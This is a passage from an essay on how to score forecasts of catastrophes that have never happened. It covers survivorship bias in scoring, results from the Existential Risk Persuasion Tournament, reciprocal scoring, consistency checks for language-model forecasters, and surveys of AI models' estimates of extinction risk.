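6. Test every version on new cases at their natural frequency. Report the ordinary score, the weighted score and tail calibration, or the matching yes-or-no checks, and say how many rare events the test contained. Include the original model with its forecasts recalibrated on separate data. If it does just as well, the special reward isn't worth the trouble.

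## Judging forecasts of catastrophes that have never happened

A forecast can't be scored until its outcome is known, and after human extinction nobody would be left to score it. Even a catastrophe that spared most people could shut down the forecasting platform or make its prizes worthless. A forecaster who cares about scores therefore only has to do well in the worlds where the catastrophe doesn't happen.

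If the true risk is q, the expected Brier score normally has one term for the catastrophe and one for survival. Only the survival term is left:

$$(1-q)\,p^2$$

If forecasts are scored only when no catastrophe happens, the best report p is zero, however high the risk q. This is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma, in which grading only the disasters makes 100% the best report. If there is a chance s that the forecaster would still get a score after a catastrophe, the best report is sq/(sq + 1 − q). For a 10% risk and a one-in-five chance of a score, that is about 2%.

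AI models can pick up the same bias even without the incentive of a prize, because every resolved question about human extinction has the answer no. Paleka and colleagues describe a related problem with testing models on past events. If a time traveller from 2035 asks you to predict whether we will find alien life before 2040, and can already grade your answer, the answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. Similarly, a model can use the fact that someone will grade its extinction forecast to infer that the answer is no, since the grader must have survived.

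Paying the forecaster first is a partial remedy. A forecaster who receives $100 now and repays only if the world survives should agree to repay more the higher they think the risk is. But at a risk of 1%, the fair repayment is only about $101 before interest. Over several decades, a small disagreement about interest rates would affect the repayment more than the risk would.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

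The largest test of other approaches began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on particular risks, such as AI or nuclear war. The rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They spent four months forecasting and debating in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. A summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute gives these median forecasts for 2100:

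| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% |

Neither side moved the other much, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

Humanity's survival to 2100 would do little to settle the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters. The experts' forecast implies a 97% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by then, and the superforecasters' implies a 99.62% chance. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts and then saw humanity survive would be only 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' forecast.

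### Track records on near-term questions

Accuracy on other questions may not show whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust. In 2025 the institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by then. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks.

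Both groups underestimated AI progress. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

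The experts look much better here. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the four results a joint probability about 65 times as high for the experts as for the superforecasters. But multiplying is only valid if the results are independent, and all four depend heavily on how fast language models improved. If the four together count as only one independent question, the ratio is about 2.8, which is modest evidence.

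The superforecasters did better than the experts on some climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The two groups tied overall, but their relative accuracy varied by subject, and someone's record on hydrogen prices is presumably weak evidence of their judgment about AI.

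Thirty-eight questions are also too few to identify the best individuals. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post in the newsletter Telling the Future, says it takes about 100 questions to separate skill from lucky guesses. Luck also weakens the measured correlation between skill and views on long-term risk. If luck explained 80% of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.13, too small to be statistically significant with 169 people. So the near-zero correlations rule out a strong link between measured accuracy and risk estimates, but not a moderate link between underlying skill and those estimates.

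Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Scoring such questions can reward forecasters for habitually expecting nothing unusual, which does little to qualify them to judge catastrophes.

### Two readings of the gap

People who side with the superforecasters can point to the experts' backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament report quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The effective altruism movement has long worried about AI risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but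 not about the near future. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when the outcome was less likely to embarrass them.

That explanation could apply to confident sceptics too. People who side with the experts can reply that superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions with horizons of a year or two, and then badly underestimated AI. Extreme views that appear only in long-range forecasts also have an innocent explanation, since someone who expects dangerous AI in 2060 has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024.

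Judging from the teams' written arguments, much of the disagreement was about what advanced AI would do, not just when it would arrive. Sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill people in remote places and expected humans to defend themselves. Worried participants listed many ways an AI could kill people, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and noted that it might need to succeed only once.

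A survey after the tournament helps separate the two issues. Among those who answered, the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2% for experts and 0.225% for superforecasters, a ninefold gap. When they were asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the medians rose to 6% and 1%, a sixfold gap. When advanced AI was instead defined by explosive economic growth, they were 3% and 1%. Only about 20 experts answered, and the wording of the extinction questions changed slightly, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But even if the superforecasters accepted that advanced AI was coming soon, a large part of the gap would probably remain, and the benchmark results don't test that part.

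### Warning signs and conditional questions

Evaluators can also ask about events that should come before a catastrophe. Forecasters estimate the chance of a warning sign, and the chance of catastrophe with and without it. Within a few years, evaluators can score the forecast of the sign and will know which estimate of the catastrophe applies.

Evaluators can also score a conditional forecast if the condition comes true and cancel the question if it doesn't. Cancelling is a form of outcome weight, but it does no harm here because it makes the best report the probability given the condition, which is what evaluators asked for. Extinction questions fail because they have an unstated condition, that someone survives to grade them.

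The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 top forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

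The sign gave anyone who accepted the experts' reasoning grounds to raise their estimate about fivefold. It also showed that the forecasters had misjudged how fast AI was improving, but it didn't test the 1.5% figure itself. With one observation a year, it would take about 2,000 years to distinguish a 1.5% annual risk from a 0.3% one using the log score.

Smaller disasters could provide evidence sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031.

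The main objection is that these events are far smaller than a global catastrophe. Killing 10% of humanity would mean more than 800 million deaths, at least 16 million times the threshold of 50. A forecaster could be right about accidents that kill dozens of people and still be badly wrong about catastrophes on that scale. A smaller disaster might even reduce the risk of a larger one, since some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules.

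In the same survey, the median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. By 2030, people should have a good idea which scenario is closer, and so which forecast to use, although actual progress may not fit either scenario neatly.

Warning signs also need precise definitions. The forecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released.

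Conditional questions about policies can also mislead. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster might expect more deaths if there is a mandate while believing that it saves lives. A forecast of catastrophe "if governments restrict AI" has the same flaw. Asking what would happen if the policy began immediately, with everything else unchanged, avoids the confusion. But we can't check the answer against outcomes, because we never see the same world both with and without the policy.

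### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters. The organizers divide people with strong records into separate groups, and each person tries to predict the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report what they find, the best way to predict them is to work out the true answer.

This depends on what forecasters believe about one another. Let θ be the truth and m the other group's average forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts a weight of α on being close to the truth and π on being close to the others, and both penalties are squared distances. With E for the forecaster's expectation, the best report is

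$$f=\frac{\alpha\,E[\theta]+\pi\,E[m]}{\alpha+\pi}$$

In the paper's model, everyone's information is unbiased, so the two expectations are equal and reporting honestly is best. If someone instead believes the risk is 5% but expects the others to say 0.5%, their best report is 2.75% with equal weights. If a prize makes π nine times as large as α, their best report falls to 0.95%.

Forecasters could also settle on a lazy answer. In the paper's example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win only if all three agree. If they all say zero, none of them gains by researching the question and giving a better answer. The remedy is to include at least one person whom the others know to be conscientious. The paper also recommends large teams that share information, so that few people know something the other side has missed, and anonymity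 to prevent collusion.

A randomized experiment gave encouraging results for short-term questions. It used data from 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. The researchers scored one group on outcomes and another on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and told a third that nobody would score them. On a standardized scale where lower is better, the median errors were:

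| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 |
| No scoring | −0.34 |

The first two were statistically indistinguishable, and both clearly beat the third. The reciprocal group did somewhat worse on a second measure, which covered each person's 5th to 95th percentile forecasts, at −0.51 against −0.61. That measure applied squared error to every percentile. This isn't a proper scoring rule, because forecasters score best by giving their mean for all five percentiles, so the second result is weak evidence against reciprocal scoring.

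It is harder to tell whether reciprocal scoring works when the panel may be wrong. Good forecasters have information about next month's oil price, so predicting their forecasts is a sensible way to approach the truth. But if they all share a mistake about AI, reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting that mistake. Someone who correctly foresaw the 2025 Olympiad result would have scored best by predicting a superforecaster median of 2.3%.

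The tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030, but asked participants separately for their own forecasts, which should reduce the temptation to distort those forecasts. Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth of these predictors, the median forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though the expert figure comes from only five people.

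Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their high scores may partly reflect familiarity. I would treat the scores as evidence of who understood the other participants, and only as weak evidence about extinction or whether the least worried forecasters judge it best.

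### Consistency checks

Forecasts can be checked for logical consistency without an outcome or a panel. For example, a forecaster who gives extinction a 3% chance by 2100 can't consistently give it a 4% chance by 2050. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested AI models on ten rules of this kind, including the rule that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, must equal the chance of both.

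They measured a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, the violation is

$$-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, the violation is about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing. That threshold is far too lenient for remote risks. A model that gives a disaster a one-in-a-million chance and its opposite 99% just passes, even though the second answer implies a 1% risk, 10,000 times as high as the first. A test for rare catastrophes should use the ratio of the two implied risks.

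Some of the checks did predict accuracy. Across the forecasters tested, violations of the conditional rule correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. More capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the link. But error rates on MMLU, a measure of general ability, correlated with the Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional rule may help predict accuracy beyond what general ability explains.

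However, when the researchers adjusted one model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts followed the targeted rules better but didn't reliably improve on the other rules or in predicting real outcomes. A model that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks, and one that gives every catastrophe a 0% chance of happening and a 100% chance of not happening can pass them all. The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% can both be consistent, so these checks are more useful for catching careless forecasters than for deciding which careful forecaster to trust.

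The checks may be more useful for testing whether a model has a stable estimate at all. In a survey of the public run alongside the tournament, asking for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage reportedly lowered the estimates by six orders of magnitude. Evaluators could easily ask an AI model the same question both ways.

### AI systems as forecasters of catastrophe

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk asked 241 language models for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models gave a figure from 3.5% to 15.8%. An earlier survey put the same question to 1,321 AI researchers, who disagreed far more. Their median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

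Kauk compared the models with the researchers but couldn't score their forecasts because there is no outcome to check them against. The models would probably do well under reciprocal scoring, because almost any of them could predict the others' median to within a few percentage points. That agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if the models learned from the same published estimates. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and the rest may have drawn on such sources without saying so.

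More expensive models gave higher risk estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This could be because more capable models judge the risk to be higher, or because they have memorized different parts of the published debate. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from training to see whether the answers persist, which would help distinguish copying from independent judgment. Varying the prompt's wording would be an easier first step, since Kauk used a single English prompt.

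Specialized AI forecasters can agree with each other too. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger asked two of them for the probability of a US-China treaty to slow AI development with verification of data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. The blogger considered such systems roughly equal to the best humans on ordinary questions, but doubted that they were as good on long-term and unprecedented events. That doubt is reasonable, but people can too easily use it to dismiss any forecast they dislike.

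Breaking a catastrophe into steps has given researchers more to check. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks human experts and language models questions such as how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if its AI can solve tasks up to a given difficulty. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), compared the models' answers with those of nine cybersecurity experts. The models gave probabilities close to the experts', but often gave lower estimates of how much AI would increase quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage. They also expressed less uncertainty, and their estimates of total risk fell further below the experts' as the AI's assumed ability rose.

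Small differences at each step can have a large effect on the total. If a model's estimates are 20% below the experts' on each of four factors that multiply together, its estimate of the total risk is 59% lower. However, the comparison can't show whether the model or the experts are right. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models as a panel of experts on cybersecurity risk and checks their estimates against results from three published benchmarks and the estimates of two human panels. Because the benchmarks have known answers, evaluators can apply proper scores to the estimates of what an AI can do. Estimates of how often criminals would use that ability, and how much damage they would cause, need separate evidence from real attacks.
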